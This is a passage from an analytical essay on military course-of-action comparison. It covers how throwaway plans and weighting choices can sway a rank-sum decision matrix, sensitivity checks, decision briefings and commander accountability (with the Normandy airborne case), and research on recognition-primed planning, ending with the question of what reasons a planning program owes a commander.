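Suppose the executive officer now removes plan C, since nobody will choose it. Plan A keeps its ranks and its total of 8. Plan B moves up from third to second on speed and surprise, so its total falls to 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. Plan B now wins, although neither plan has changed.

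The reversal happens because plan C ranked between A and B on speed and surprise. Removing C cuts B's deficit on each of those criteria from two places to one, so its combined deficit falls from four points to two. C ranked last on losses, simplicity and sustainment, so B's combined lead over A on those three criteria is three points with or without C.

A decision matrix that adds up ranks uses the same arithmetic as the Borda count, a voting method, with criteria in place of voters and plans in place of candidates. In both, an option with no chance of winning can change which of the others wins.

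Plan C is worse than plan A on every criterion, so no commander who accepted these criteria would pick it over A. But it stays in the table because it passed screening. A throwaway course of action that passes screening can have the same effect. An officer who favored plan A would have a reason to keep C in the table, and setting the criteria in advance would not prevent this.

The staff did not write plan C to measure the gap between A and B on speed. One could still defend the result by arguing that C's place between them suggests a wide gap, but a different third plan could have widened the gap on other criteria instead. If that plan had come last on speed and surprise, and between B and A on everything else, the totals for A and B would have been 11 and 7.

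A staff can guard against this by also comparing the plans two at a time. Plan B beats both plan A and plan C on the same three of the five criteria. When the plan with the best total loses one of these comparisons, as A does here, the staff should find out why before recommending it.

In many matrices, removing a losing plan does not change the winner. In an example from Radovanović and colleagues, three plans score 37, 31 and 40 on ten weighted criteria, and the second plan wins because it has the lowest total. It beats the first plan on criteria with a combined weight of 11 and loses on criteria with a combined weight of 7. Against the third plan, those weights are 12 and 6. The second plan would therefore still win if either rival were removed.

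### Weighting mistakes

The most important criterion should get the largest weight, even though the lowest total wins. Schropfer (2016), in the *Army Chemical Review*, explains that a weight works as a penalty for doing badly, and a larger weight makes the penalty larger. Suppose plan 1 is better on the more important of two criteria and plan 2 is better on the other. Doubling the more important criterion gives totals of 4 and 5, so plan 1 wins. Doubling the other one gives 5 and 4, and the staff recommends the wrong plan. Giving the most important criterion the smallest weight may have been a common mistake, since the Army's April 2016 change to FM 6-0 corrected errors in how to weight criteria.

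A staff can also make one weight so large that the other criteria stop mattering. Suppose a staff compares two plans, and on each criterion the better plan scores 1 and the worse plan scores 2. Each score is multiplied by the criterion's weight, and the plan with the lower total wins. A plan therefore wins if the criteria on which it is better have more than half the total weight. If one weight is greater than the sum of all the others, that criterion alone decides the result.

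Schropfer's example has four criteria, with weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1. Plan A is better on the first and plan B on the other three. The totals are:

- Plan A: 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 18
- Plan B: 6 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 18

The plans tie because the largest weight equals the sum of the others, and Schropfer expects the staff to choose the plan that is better on the most important criterion. If the largest weight is 5, plan B wins 17 to 16. He recommends keeping the largest weight at least one below the sum of the others. With only three criteria, there is no room for this, because if two of them have a weight of 1, giving the third a weight of 2 already makes a tie possible.

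Schropfer showed the rule only for two plans. With three, a plan can be two places behind another on a criterion instead of one, so the other criteria can make up to twice as much difference to the scores. One criterion is certain to decide the result only if its weight is more than twice the sum of the other weights. Suppose speed has a weight of 5 and four other criteria each have a weight of 1. A plan that is first on speed and third on everything else scores 5 + 12 = 17. A plan that is second on speed and first on everything else scores 10 + 4 = 14 and wins.

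If a commander wants speed above all else, it is clearer to say so and choose the fastest acceptable plan than to build a matrix in which four of the five columns have no effect.

### What ranks leave out

Plan A loses 20 vehicles and plan B loses 12. If plan B lost 19, or only one, its rank would still be 1 and the matrix would look the same, although the commander would probably care a great deal about the difference.

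This also makes the weights hard to interpret. Equal weights for speed and losses mean that one place on speed is worth as much as one place on losses. The staff agreed on the weights before it had any plans, which protects against bias, but it could not know then whether one place on losses would mean eight vehicles or eighty. A sensible compromise is to revisit the weights after the wargame and keep both sets on record, so that the commander can see what changed and ask why.

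Other methods keep the sizes of the differences between plans, which ranks leave out. Radovanović and colleagues use one called EDAS, which measures how far each plan is from the average of all the plans. The average loss at the river is 22 vehicles. Plan B loses 45 percent fewer than that, plan A 9 percent fewer and plan C 55 percent more, so A and B are closer to each other than either is to C.

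But plan C still affects the comparison, because its losses are part of the average. Without plan C, the average is 16, plan B is 25 percent better and plan A is 25 percent worse. The gap between A and B grows from 36 percentage points to 50, although neither plan has changed. A staff that switched to this method would therefore still need to check how dropping a plan affects the comparison.

### Checking how sensitive the result is

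In a sensitivity check, the staff changes one weight at a time, finds the value at which the winner changes, and asks whether the commander could reasonably choose that weight. With all three river plans in the table, doubling the weight of losses ties A and B at 10 points each. Tripling it makes B the winner, with a lower total of 11 to A's 12. Plan A therefore leads only if the commander considers losses less than twice as important as each of the other criteria.

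Without plan C, B leads A with a total of 7 to 8, where the lower total is better. Doubling the weight of speed produces a tie at 9, and tripling it puts A ahead, 10 to 11. Each lead is only one point, and reasonable commanders could disagree about which plan to choose.

Radovanović and colleagues call for such a test because the winning plan in their example ranks last for air defense, which has a weight of only 1. Raising that weight to 4 would tie the first two plans at 40 points, and raising it to 5 would make the first plan win with the lower total, 41 to 43. The heaviest weight in the table is 4, for artillery and other fires, so the first plan wins only if air defense outweighs every other criterion. They also point out that the commander could ask the higher headquarters for more air defense, which would fix the plan's weakness directly.

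The ranks need checking too, because one close judgment can change the winner as easily as a large change in the weights. On simplicity, plan A has three moments when two units must act together and plan B has two. The difference is small, and another officer might count differently. If the two plans swapped places on that criterion, A would beat B by 7 to 8 even without plan C in the table.

### Comparing the plans against each enemy plan

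All these totals assume that the enemy reserve goes north. NATO asks for a separate comparison, which at the river is more informative than the matrix. The staff rates how well each plan coped with the most likely and most dangerous enemy courses of action, and records the expected effectiveness, likely costs and risks for each pairing.

| | Reserve goes north (more likely) | Reserve goes south |
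|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Takes the bridge half an hour before the reserve arrives; loses about 20 vehicles; wrecks could block the road | Faces one company at the bridge; light losses |
| Plan B | Faces one company at the ford; loses about 12 vehicles; water could rise | Faces a company and an armored battalion at the ford; heavy losses, and the crossing may fail |
| Plan C | Likely to cross in the south; the northern battalion may suffer badly; loses about 34 vehicles | Likely to cross in the north; the southern battalion may suffer badly |

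If the reserve goes south, plan A also becomes the best plan on losses. It then beats plan B on three of the five criteria and wins whether or not plan C is included. The case for plan B depends heavily on where the reserve goes, but the matrix doesn't show this. Before accepting the risk of plan B, the staff would want to know how much more likely the reserve is to go north than south.

NATO staffs are supposed to recommend the plan with the highest probability of success whose costs and risks the commander can accept. A rank total doesn't measure that probability, so a plan could have the lowest, and therefore best, total because it is quick, simple and easy to supply, yet still be the most likely to fail.

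### What the matrix is good for

Sources disagree about how objective the matrix is. Marine Corps University teaches that simple ranking minimizes perceptual bias. Radovanović and colleagues argue that the usual method does nothing to reduce subjectivity. The U.S. Army calls COA comparison "an objective process" but warns that the judgments behind the matrix may be highly subjective and can change dramatically during the process.

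The critics have the better argument, because multiplying and adding opinions cannot make them more accurate. Ranking the plans on each criterion separately may still help, since an officer who favors plan B and also ranks it simplest has to say so openly, and others can object. None of these sources tested whether this happens. The method that Radovanović and colleagues prefer also starts from officers' ratings, so it organizes subjective judgments more carefully but does not remove them.

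In its manual, the U.S. Army tells commanders and staffs not to rely solely on the matrix, which "only provides a partial basis for a solution". It says that comparing the plans on each criterion is probably more useful than comparing their totals. The commander may choose a plan that did not have the lowest total. The Army also wants the chosen plan to leave the force well placed for later operations and give subordinate leaders room for initiative, but these qualities affect the total only if they are among the criteria.

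Marine Corps University's *6-15 Comparison Matrix* describes the table as a way to help the commander understand the relative merits of the plans. It does this well when people read the rows and columns and treat the total as secondary. In the river example, the table shows that plan C is worse than plan A on every criterion, so the staff can drop it. It also shows that the staff has to weigh speed and surprise against losses, simplicity and sustainment. If two officers disagree about which plan wins, they can find the rank or weight behind the disagreement and argue about that.

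The staff should record the reasons for each rank alongside it. Before filling in a matrix, Army staffs list each plan's advantages and disadvantages. In the U.S. Army's sample list, one plan avoids major terrain obstacles but meets stronger resistance at the start, while the other protects its flanks well but may need the division's reserve early. A commander can't question a 2 under "maneuver" in the same way as those statements. In the river example, the staff could write that plan A opens the crossing forty minutes sooner and gives the enemy half as much warning, while plan B saves about eight vehicles if the reserve goes north and may fail if it goes south.

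## The decision briefing and the commander's choice

The comparison left plans A and B one point apart, and which one won depended on whether plan C stayed in the table. The staff must now recommend one plan and defend it to the commander, usually at a decision briefing, though NATO also allows this in writing. Suppose the staff recommends plan A.

### What the staff presents

NATO and the American services want much the same things in the briefing, in roughly this order.

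| Part of the briefing | At the river |
|---|---|
| Updated situation | What the division intends, the state of the three battalions, the latest reports on the enemy reserve and the weather |
| Assumptions | The reserve will go north, the bridge will stay standing, the ford will stay shallow |
| Each plan | Statement and sketch, with any changes since the commander last saw them |
| Wargame results | For plan A, the shelling on the embankment, the attack on the hill and the 0415 decision point |
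| Comparison | Plan A opens the crossing forty minutes sooner; plan B loses about eight fewer vehicles if the reserve goes north |
| Risks | Under plan A, wrecks could block the road or the enemy could blow up the bridge; under plan B, the reserve could go south |
| Recommendation | Plan A, with the objections of any officer who disagrees |

The briefing starts with the situation because all three plans depend on it and the staff's information may be hours old. If rain has started in the hills since the morning, the commander should hear about it before anyone argues for the ford. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also has the staff restate the intent of the commanders one and two levels up. In the river example, this reminds the commander that the division needs a usable crossing.

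The staff should link each assumption to the plans that depend on it. The assumption that the ford is shallow, for example, belongs under plan A as well as plan B, because plan A's branch also uses the ford.

The executive officer then points out what the wargame changed in each plan. Marine Corps University teaches a separate, earlier briefing for this, which covers new tasks, branches, shortages and risks. The commander approves any changes at the end of that briefing, so the staff compares versions the commander has already seen. Without the earlier briefing, the brigade commander might learn only at the decision briefing that plan A now includes a night attack on a hill.

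Staff officers often disagree about the recommendation. If they can't agree, the executive officer chooses, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned says the commander should be told about any significant disagreement. The U.S. Army War College goes further, saying dissenting officers should speak at the briefing, with subordinate commanders in the room or on a video link. At the river, the intelligence officer, who has said all along that the reserve will probably go north, might argue for plan B. The commander can then ask how sure the intelligence officer is.

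### The commander's options

A NATO commander may accept a plan in full, accept it with modifications, merge two or more plans, or order the staff to develop a new one. The U.S. Army War College's list also includes choosing a plan other than the recommended one and deferring the decision to consult others. For any of these options, the commander has to know how the parts of a plan depend on each other.

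This is true even of accepting plan A as it stands. The company that takes the hill has to set out on foot at midnight. If the commander waits until one in the morning to accept the plan, the company will reach the hill too late to protect the column.

Suppose the commander likes plan A but wants a wider margin over the enemy reserve, and proposes that First Battalion leave at 0200 instead of 0300. The company would then have to set out for the hill at 2300, and the artillery would have to start laying smoke at 0255. The margin would still be half an hour, because in the wargame the reserve set off when the column came under fire. If the column left an hour earlier, the reserve would also come north an hour earlier.

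The change does help with the branch. The deadline for sending two battalions to the ford stays at about 0415 because it depends on dawn. If the shelling starts at 0300, the commander has 75 minutes to see whether the road clears, instead of 15. Someone who had only plan A's timetable could not work this out, because it would list both the reserve's arrival and the 0415 deadline as clock times without showing that only the arrival moves with the column.

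Under the Army's procedure, the staff must wargame a modified plan again and return with the results and a recommendation. One more turn would take at least an hour, so a brigade commander short of time will be tempted to treat the change as too small to test.

The commander might want to combine the speed of plan A with the light losses of plan B by sending two battalions to the bridge and one to the ford. But plan B's losses were light because the whole brigade faced a single company at the ford, a ratio of nine to one. One battalion would have a ratio of only three to one. The merged plan might also need the same engineers twice, to clear wrecks in the north and to lay matting on the banks in the south. Each original plan passed screening because it had all the engineers to itself. The merged plan also looks a lot like plan C, which came last.

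If the commander rejects all three plans, the staff goes back to developing courses of action, or even to mission analysis. It needs to know what was wrong with the old plans, or it may repeat the fault. "All three plans leave the reserve free to move, so find a way to delay it on the road" gives the planners more to work on than "Find me something better." The commander also has to weigh the delay, because every hour the staff spends on a fourth plan is an hour the battalions lose for their own preparation.

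### Who uses the reasons afterwards

Before the commander decides, NATO requires a set of prioritized plans, the staff's recommendation, the rationale for selecting it, and the commander's own analysis behind the selection criteria. The staff therefore has to give its reasons early enough for the commander to challenge them. NATO also says the commander should explain the rationale for the decision when making it, including the acceptance of risks.

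The commander's reasons for choosing a plan can differ from the staff's reasons for recommending one. For example, the staff may recommend plan A, but the commander picks plan B because the brigade will need its vehicles for another attack the next day. The people who carry out plan B need to know that reason, because the staff's case for plan A is of no use to them.

The higher commander is one of the people who need the reasoning behind the choice. In NATO, the commander sends the concept of operations, a fuller version of the chosen plan, to the next level up and can't finalize the detailed plan until that level approves the concept. For the largest American operations, the U.S. Army War College describes a review of whether a plan is proportional and worth the expected costs, which nobody could judge from a timetable.

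A brigade commander may accept many risks alone, but according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, any risk that might endanger the higher commander's mission needs that commander's approval. The demolition of the bridge is such a risk because it might leave the division with nowhere to cross. The division commander might reject plan A for that reason, or might know that the division has enough bridging equipment to replace a broken span.

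Subordinates need the reasons when the plan fails and they can't reach the commander. NATO relies on mission command, in which the commander sets the intent and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Suppose the radios fail at 0410 with wrecks still on the embankment. The commander of Second Battalion, waiting at the crossroads, knows that the purpose is to open a crossing by dawn and that the branch to the ford makes sense only if the enemy reserve has gone north. If scouts report that it has, the battalion can move to the ford without orders. An officer who knew only that the battalion was to follow First Battalion over the bridge would probably wait. The Sri Lanka Navy's transition from planning to execution includes handing over the "rationale for key decisions".

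The brigade's staff keeps checking the plan's assumptions after the order goes out, and it needs the reasons for the plan to recognize when an assumption no longer holds. Suppose the commander accepted the risk of a blocked road because the ford offered a way out, and the midnight patrol then finds the ford too deep for vehicles. An officer who knows that reason will wake the commander, but one who thinks of plan A as an attack on the bridge might file the report and move on.

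### Who is responsible

The commander weighs the staff's recommendation along with their own experience and judgment, and remains responsible for the decision even when they follow the staff's advice. US Army commanders state in their final planning guidance what risk they are willing to accept, so the people who will face that risk can see who accepted it.

This arrangement also separates questions of expertise from questions the commander must decide. An artillery officer may know far better than the commander whether the smoke will last, but the commander decides whether a crossing is worth losing a fifth of a battalion's vehicles.

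### Eisenhower and the airborne landings

General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander in Europe, faced a disagreement of this kind shortly before the invasion of Normandy. The plan included landing two American airborne divisions, the 82nd and the 101st, behind the beach code-named Utah. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history, states that the plan was to carry more than 17,000 men. Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the Allied tactical air forces for the invasion, wanted Eisenhower to cancel the American landings. Balkoski (2014), in *The Most Glorious Episode in Our History*, quotes his letter of 29 May 1944, eight days before the invasion, in which he wrote that he was "very unhappy about the U.S. airborne operations as now planned".

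Leigh-Mallory argued that German guns would shoot down much of the force and that German troops would overwhelm the rest. According to Haskew, a historian, some estimates were that the Germans would shoot down 70 percent of the gliders and half of the American paratroop planes. Other accounts differ on what the numbers measured. The Pritzker Military Museum & Library's *Secret Cable from General Eisenhower to General Marshall Reporting on Airborne Success* says the prediction was that nearly half of the airborne troops would become casualties, while Balkoski links the 70 percent to the danger of landing gliders at night in Normandy's small fields. The difference between losing planes and losing troops matters when checking the forecast, because a plane could drop its paratroopers safely and crash on the way home.

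The case for the airborne landings began with the terrain behind Utah Beach. The Germans had flooded it, and only four causeways led inland. If the Germans held those, they could pin the seaborne troops on the beach. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces in the assault, considered the causeways vital to his plan. Eisenhower judged the airborne landings feasible and worth the risk, because without them the Utah landing might fail, which would cripple the whole invasion.

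Utah's importance alone could not settle the argument. If half the paratroopers had died before they landed, the survivors might have been too few to take the causeways, and the Allies would have suffered the losses without the benefit. Eisenhower therefore also had to doubt the forecast. There were grounds for doubt because the paratroopers would arrive in darkness and the planners had chosen a route from the west that avoided most of the German antiaircraft guns.

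In February, Eisenhower had turned down a much bolder plan to land airborne divisions about 70 miles east of Caen, although General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, strongly supported it. Eisenhower feared that lightly armed troops who could not move far would be surrounded before the seaborne forces reached them. Behind Utah, however, guns and tanks from the beach could reach the paratroopers within hours.

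The plan Leigh-Mallory criticized was also only two days old. The 82nd Division was originally going to land more than 20 miles from Utah and keep German reinforcements out of the peninsula. In late May the Allies learned that those reinforcements had already arrived. They canceled the plan on 26 May and the next day moved the division's landing close to the 101st, so that the two divisions could support each other. The planners could keep the aircraft loading as it was, but they had to revise the routes and timings.

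At eight in the morning on 6 June, Eisenhower cabled Marshall that the Allies had lost about 30 of approximately 1,250 airplanes, or 2.4 percent. *Operation OVERLORD (1944)* reproduces the cable. The figure of 1,250 seems to include British aircraft, since the official history counts a little over 900 American planes. Even if all 30 lost planes were American, the American loss rate would be only about 3 percent.

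This early report did not cover most of the American gliders, which flew that evening and the next day. The museum describes glider losses as heavy, though lower than predicted. The cable also said that the airborne troops had "apparently landed in good order", which was too optimistic. Only about 30 percent of the British pilots on the night drop hit their zones, and the American drops were even less accurate.

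Leigh-Mallory's forecast of losses among the paratroop planes was clearly far too high for that night. But the 1,250 flights shared the same weather and the same element of surprise, so they were not independent tests of the forecast. An earlier warning to the Germans could have raised losses across the whole force. The danger was still real. On the morning of 7 June, about 150 planes reached the drop area in daylight with supplies, and moderate small-arms fire brought down ten of them and damaged 92 others.

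Eisenhower carried a short statement to release if the invasion failed, which ended, "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone." According to Macmillan's *Accountability Without Caveats*, a book chapter about the note, Eisenhower told his naval aide that he had written one for every major operation he was responsible for. If he had canceled the landings on his air commander's advice and then lost the beach, he would have been responsible for that too.

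The low aircraft losses support Eisenhower's judgment that the airborne landings were feasible, but they don't prove that he weighed the risk well, since a reckless commander could have been just as lucky. His other reason for going ahead was that Utah might have failed without the paratroopers. The outcome couldn't test this because the Allies never attempted the beach without them.

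## Whether staffs really choose by comparing plans

The briefing at the river would present plan A as the winner of a comparison even if the commander had chosen it before the staff compared anything. The brigade commander, who has attacked bridges before, might have read the order at noon and settled on the northern road within minutes. The staff might then have written plans B and C because the process requires alternatives, and ranked plan A ahead of them. If commanders usually choose this way, the reasons in the briefing had no influence on the choice, and the seven steps only record reasons. Some research supports this objection.

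### Recognizing a workable plan

Klein's (1993) recognition-primed decision model, in *Decision Making in Action*, describes how people make rapid decisions. They recognize a situation as typical, which brings a typical COA to mind. They then evaluate that COA by mental simulation, imagining how it would play out. If they foresee a problem, they try to fix it, and they turn to another option only if they can't. Klein, a psychologist, began this work in the 1980s by studying how commanders make decisions at fires.

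At the river, such a commander would see a weakly held bridge with a good road leading to it and think of a night attack up the road. The commander would then imagine the drive, notice the embankment and the hill above it, add a company to take the hill, and accept the plan. The result is much like plan A after the wargame, but the commander asked only whether it would work and never compared it with plan B. Researchers call this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough.

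Klein and colleagues also found that the first move skilled chess players think of is usually a good one. Later research found that when skilled people dropped their first option for a later one, the later one was worse on average. These findings may not apply to a brigade commander. A chess player can see the whole board, and a strong player has seen thousands of similar positions, but a commander can't see where the enemy reserve will go and may never have crossed a defended river outside an exercise.

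### Planning with a single plan

*A Recognitional Planning Model* (Schmitt and Klein, 1999) sets out a planning method for military staffs based on recognition. It draws on nine studies, one on emergencies at nuclear power plants and the rest on military planning and command. In the military studies, researchers observed Army, Navy and Marine command posts, mainly during exercises. Planners worked out the mission and a rough plan at the same time and rarely developed several plans side by side. Most staffs ignored the official steps unless someone was checking whether they followed doctrine. Schmitt and Klein also cite a 1996 study in which the commander came up with better options than the staff did, in a fraction of the time.

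In Schmitt and Klein's method, the commander settles on a rough plan early, often with a few trusted advisers. The staff then checks that the plan is feasible, breaks it into tasks for each unit, and wargames it against several enemy plans. If it holds up, the staff adopts it, and Schmitt and Klein see no reason to compare it with alternatives.

This changes how a staff spends its wargaming time. According to Schmitt and Klein, staffs typically play three of their own plans against the most likely enemy plan. In Schmitt and Klein's method, the staff plays one plan against several enemy plans. At the river, the staff could play plan A with the reserve going north, with the reserve going south, and with the enemy blowing up the bridge. It never tried the last of these in the original wargame. The staff would learn more about plan A, but it would not find out that plan B loses eight fewer vehicles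 if the reserve goes north.

The observations are good evidence that staffs often don't follow the official steps, but weaker evidence that comparing plans is useless, because the researchers didn't give the same problem to staffs using different methods. Schmitt and Klein also report that they never saw a wargame eliminate a plan. They think earlier analysis had already removed the bad plans, but a wargame with a passive enemy would also eliminate none.

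In 2003 the Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tried the method in a two-week experiment. Retired senior officers and serving officers formed a makeshift brigade staff and trained for two days. They then spent five days planning three offensive operations, followed by a stability and support mission, in a scenario set around the Caspian Sea. Researchers observed them, gave them questionnaires and interviewed key staff members. The participants estimated, without a measured comparison, that the method took at least 30 percent less time than the military decision-making process (MDMP). Some worried that they had rushed through mission analysis to get to the plan.

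The method still required the commander to give reasons. In a "commander's interview", staff officers and subordinate commanders could question the commander about the thinking behind the plan. The staff also held a "premortem" to look for critical flaws in the plan. This was meant to be optional, but the staff insisted on it in every round and moved it earlier each time.

### Thunholm's experiments

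Peter Thunholm, a Swedish army officer and psychologist, compared the two ways of planning more directly. His Swedish conference paper on tactical decisions, *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (Thunholm, 2000), criticized how his army trained officers to plan. Officers had to prepare at least two enemy plans and three fairly detailed plans of their own, each running to the end of the battle, and then recommend one. Thunholm thought this took too long and left too little time to understand the situation. He also argued that three such plans can't capture a real battle, in which each side keeps reacting to the other. He preferred an acceptable plan now to a better one that might be out of date by the time it was ready.

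His alternative, the planning-under-time-pressure model, has three steps:

1. The staff asks what it must accomplish, and draws the result it wants on a map.
2. It asks how it could do this. It assesses the situation, sketches rough plans and defines criteria for success.
3. It asks how it will do this. It develops one credible plan, simulates it, fixes it and decides. It then writes orders for the opening stage and prepares for contingencies.

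A quicker version leaves out the rough plans.

Thunholm (2006), in *The Planning Under Time pressure model*, summarized two experiments that compared this model with the Swedish army's traditional one. Participants decided significantly faster with the new model, and division-level planning groups were about 20 percent faster. On average, decision quality was the same in the first experiment and higher with the new model in the second. Participants were also more confident in their decisions with the new model, and rated it 5.1 for planning under realistic conditions, against 2.7 for the traditional one. They felt more time pressure with the traditional model, although the two groups did not differ in physical or psychological arousal.

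Thunholm was testing his own model, and his summary leaves out the number of participants, the rating scale and how he measured quality. His model also lets staffs sketch alternatives, so the experiments do not show what happens when staffs consider none. Still, neither experiment found the improvement in plan quality that defenders of the traditional process would expect from comparing detailed plans.

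The finding most relevant to the objection is Thunholm's report that 90 percent of participants committed themselves to a COA before the "correct" moment according to the model. The model puts the decision late in the process, but that evidently doesn't stop people from deciding sooner.

By 2006 this was the only tactical planning model that the Swedish National Defence College taught to army and navy officers. Swedish forces use it mainly at lower tactical levels, according to Wallin's *Rethinking military planning*. The Canadian paper *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures* (Bryant, 2005) also recommends choosing one COA early. Bryant would have staffs analyze their assumptions explicitly but use the wargame to synchronize the plan, not to evaluate it. In the river example, the staff would use the wargame to decide when to start the smoke, having already settled on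 plan A.

### Directed plans and throwaways

Staffs that follow the official process can also end up with only one serious plan. The commander tells them to develop a particular plan, called a directed course of action (COA), and they add throwaway alternatives. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, writes that choosing a COA feels redundant to staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)". Brender is a retired major who has taught the MDMP and was chief of operations at the Army's National Training Center. He gives no figures for how common the practice is.

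Presenting a directed plan with two throwaway alternatives is worse than presenting it alone, because the briefing falsely implies that the commander had a choice. Including a throwaway in the decision matrix can also change which of the other plans ranks first.

Brender's remedy is to derive both the plans and the evaluation criteria from a single list of risks. During mission analysis, the staff lists whatever stands in the way of the mission, such as enemy forces, difficult ground or a shortage of fuel. It rates each risk by its likelihood and potential harm, in numbers where possible. Risks to the mission, such as arriving late, rank above risks to the force, such as losing vehicles. The staff then thinks of several general ways to counter each risk, and different counters lead to different plans.

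At the river, the enemy reserve is a major risk. The staff could take a crossing before the reserve arrives (plan A), cross where the reserve isn't (plan B), or attack both sites so that the reserve can't cover both (plan C). Because each plan starts from a way to counter that risk, it has a reason for being considered that a throwaway plan lacks.

After the wargame, the staff picks two to four of the highest risks as its evaluation criteria, with at least one risk to the mission and one to the force. It weights these risks and recommends the plan that leaves the lowest total. The staff can show amounts as well as ranks. In Brender's example, artillery fire keeps enemy air defenses from shooting for sixty minutes, while a deception does so for only thirty.

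This is better than inventing criteria after the wargame, but a staff can still favor a plan. Suppose the brigade ranks only plans A and B, using lateness as the risk to the mission and vehicle losses as the risk to the force. Plan A opens the crossing sooner, and lateness must have the larger weight, so plan A wins whatever the exact weights. An officer who wanted plan A would only have to choose those two criteria. Brender prefers three criteria, which makes the result less automatic, but the planner still chooses the risks and their weights.

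He also tells staffs to avoid risks they can't measure, such as the enemy's resolve. At the river, however, the number of vehicles lost depends on where the enemy commander decides to send the reserve. The staff can count the vehicles in that reserve but has to judge where they will go.

Brender also answers planners who think the two rejected plans are wasted work. He argues that those plans could have accomplished the mission, so they can become branches or deception plans. An enemy is more likely to believe a plan that could have worked. The brigade could use plan B as a deception by sending a few engineers to make noise at the ford, hoping to draw the reserve south.

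This works only if the rejected plans were serious, because a throwaway plan would make a poor branch and an unconvincing deception. Even a good plan may not serve both purposes at once. If the deception at the ford succeeds, the reserve will be in the south, so plan A can no longer use the ford as a safe alternative to the bridge.

A division's daily schedule can also keep its staff from comparing plans. The U.S. Army's January 2026 paper, which reported that most divisions in large exercises skip COA analysis, attributes this partly to their schedules. Divisions typically give the planning cell one working meeting a day and try to both develop and analyze COAs in it. The Army's trainers say this doesn't work because a staff can't analyze a plan it hasn't finished developing. The trainers see few such exercises each year, and Mower, Sabella and colleagues (2026), in *FY 25 Mission Command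 Training Program*, count only five in fiscal year 2025.

The trainers mainly recommend more wargaming. By default, they want the cell that prepares the next fight to take the plan it receives and play it through on a tabletop. For changes during a battle, that cell can also use a shorter Army method that starts from the existing order, then refines and validates a COA. Both recommendations are closer to Schmitt and Klein's approach than to a full comparison of three plans.

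### Whether machines face a double standard

Suppose a developer offers the brigade a program that produces only a timetable for plan A. When the staff asks for reasons, the developer replies that officers also choose first and find reasons later, and that armies accept their plans anyway. The developer adds that if the program's plans are at least as good, it is unfair to ask more of a machine than of a person.

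This argument confuses finding a plan with justifying it. The research on recognition concerns how people find plans and when they commit to them, but a justification can be sound even if someone works it out afterwards. By the same standard, the program could find plan A by any method, as long as the commander received reasons that someone could check.

The experiments didn't test whether staffs could justify their plans. In his 2000 paper, Thunholm lists three purposes of a planning model: to serve as a checklist, to give officers a common method, and to help them solve problems. He doesn't list giving other people grounds to accept the plan. He does want the people who carry out a plan to find it credible, but a plan can seem credible without being sound. In his first experiment, participants were more confident when they used the new model, although their decisions were no better on average.

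Separating the two tasks does not remove the problem entirely, because someone who has already chosen plan A will tend to look for reasons in its favor. Even if every reason on the slide is true, the list may mislead by leaving out the possibility that the enemy blows up the bridge. The commander can check a claim in the briefing but may not notice one that is missing. An alternative helps only if it is serious enough for someone to argue for it, because an officer who prefers plan B has a motive to mention the bridge.

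The commander also has to take some claims on trust, such as the executive officer's ruling that First Battalion will take the bridge at 0500. Thunholm defends such judgments. He argues that people can interpret complex patterns without being aware of it, so an officer's preference may be legitimate even if the officer can't derive it from stated premises.

If an army accepts this from officers, the developer can fairly ask for similar trust in a program with a good record. The commander would need to know how the program got that record. Success against a simulated enemy that never shells the road would be weak evidence for plan A. But an officer's experience of river crossings in peacetime has a similar limitation, so the developer's complaint is partly justified.

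Another reply to the developer is that a commander can question an officer, and the officer can withdraw a claim. Suppose the operations officer says the commander can wait until 0415 before sending two battalions to the ford. The commander asks about mud on the track, and the officer withdraws the 0415 deadline for one of 0340. But First Battalion doesn't reach the embankment until about 0400, so the commander would have to decide on the ford before knowing whether the northern road was blocked. The branch no longer protects plan A against that risk, and the staff has to find another way to handle it. A commander given only a timetable would have had no claim to question and might never have discovered the problem.

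Officers may not be this candid in practice. A staff that adds throwaway alternatives to the commander's directed plan is unlikely to tell the commander that the plan is flawed. None of these studies measured how often officers withdraw a claim under questioning, or whether doing so changes the decision. Machines can be questioned too. A program that stored the distances and speeds could recalculate the 0415 deadline at once, perhaps more reliably than a tired officer. A language model could answer in full sentences, though it may invent its reasons.

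Officers and machines therefore differ less than it first appears. A commander who can't question a recommendation has the same problem whether it came from a program or from an officer who refuses to discuss it. Evidence that officers rationalize is a reason to improve how staffs work, but it doesn't make an unexplained timetable any easier to check. A brigade commander who has already settled on plan A by noon would do better to say so. The staff could then skip the throwaway plans and use the time to look for ways plan A might fail.

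## Why an optimal plan is not yet a reason to choose it

In the mathematical sense, a plan is optimal if no other plan scores higher, which does not necessarily make it the best plan for this brigade tonight. So when a commander wants reasons, a developer whose program produces only a timetable cannot settle the matter by replying instead that the timetable is optimal and that anyone who rejects it must be choosing something worse.

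### What "optimal" means

A program that searches for the best plan needs four inputs. The objective, *U*, gives every outcome a score, for example 1 if the division can cross by 0600 and 0 if it can't. The simulator, *M*, gives the probability of each outcome once both sides have chosen what to do. The model of the enemy, *E*, gives the probability of each enemy action. The starting situation, *s*, records where the units are, how deep the ford is, and so on. The expected score of a plan *x* is

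V(*x*) = the sum, over every enemy action *e* and outcome *o*, of E(*e*, given *s*) × M(*o*, given *x*, *e* and *s*) × U(*o*)

A plan is optimal if no other plan that the simulator permits has a higher V. The definition also covers policies. In reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and *x* is then that rule instead of a written plan.

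For the river, suppose the staff gives the program these invented probabilities of opening a crossing by dawn.

| | Enemy reserve in the north | Enemy reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Attack south | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The figure of 0.3 takes into account moves the staff never played, such as the demolition of the bridge. It may look low because plan A took the bridge in its wargame with the reserve coming north, but that result was one ruling on one line of play.

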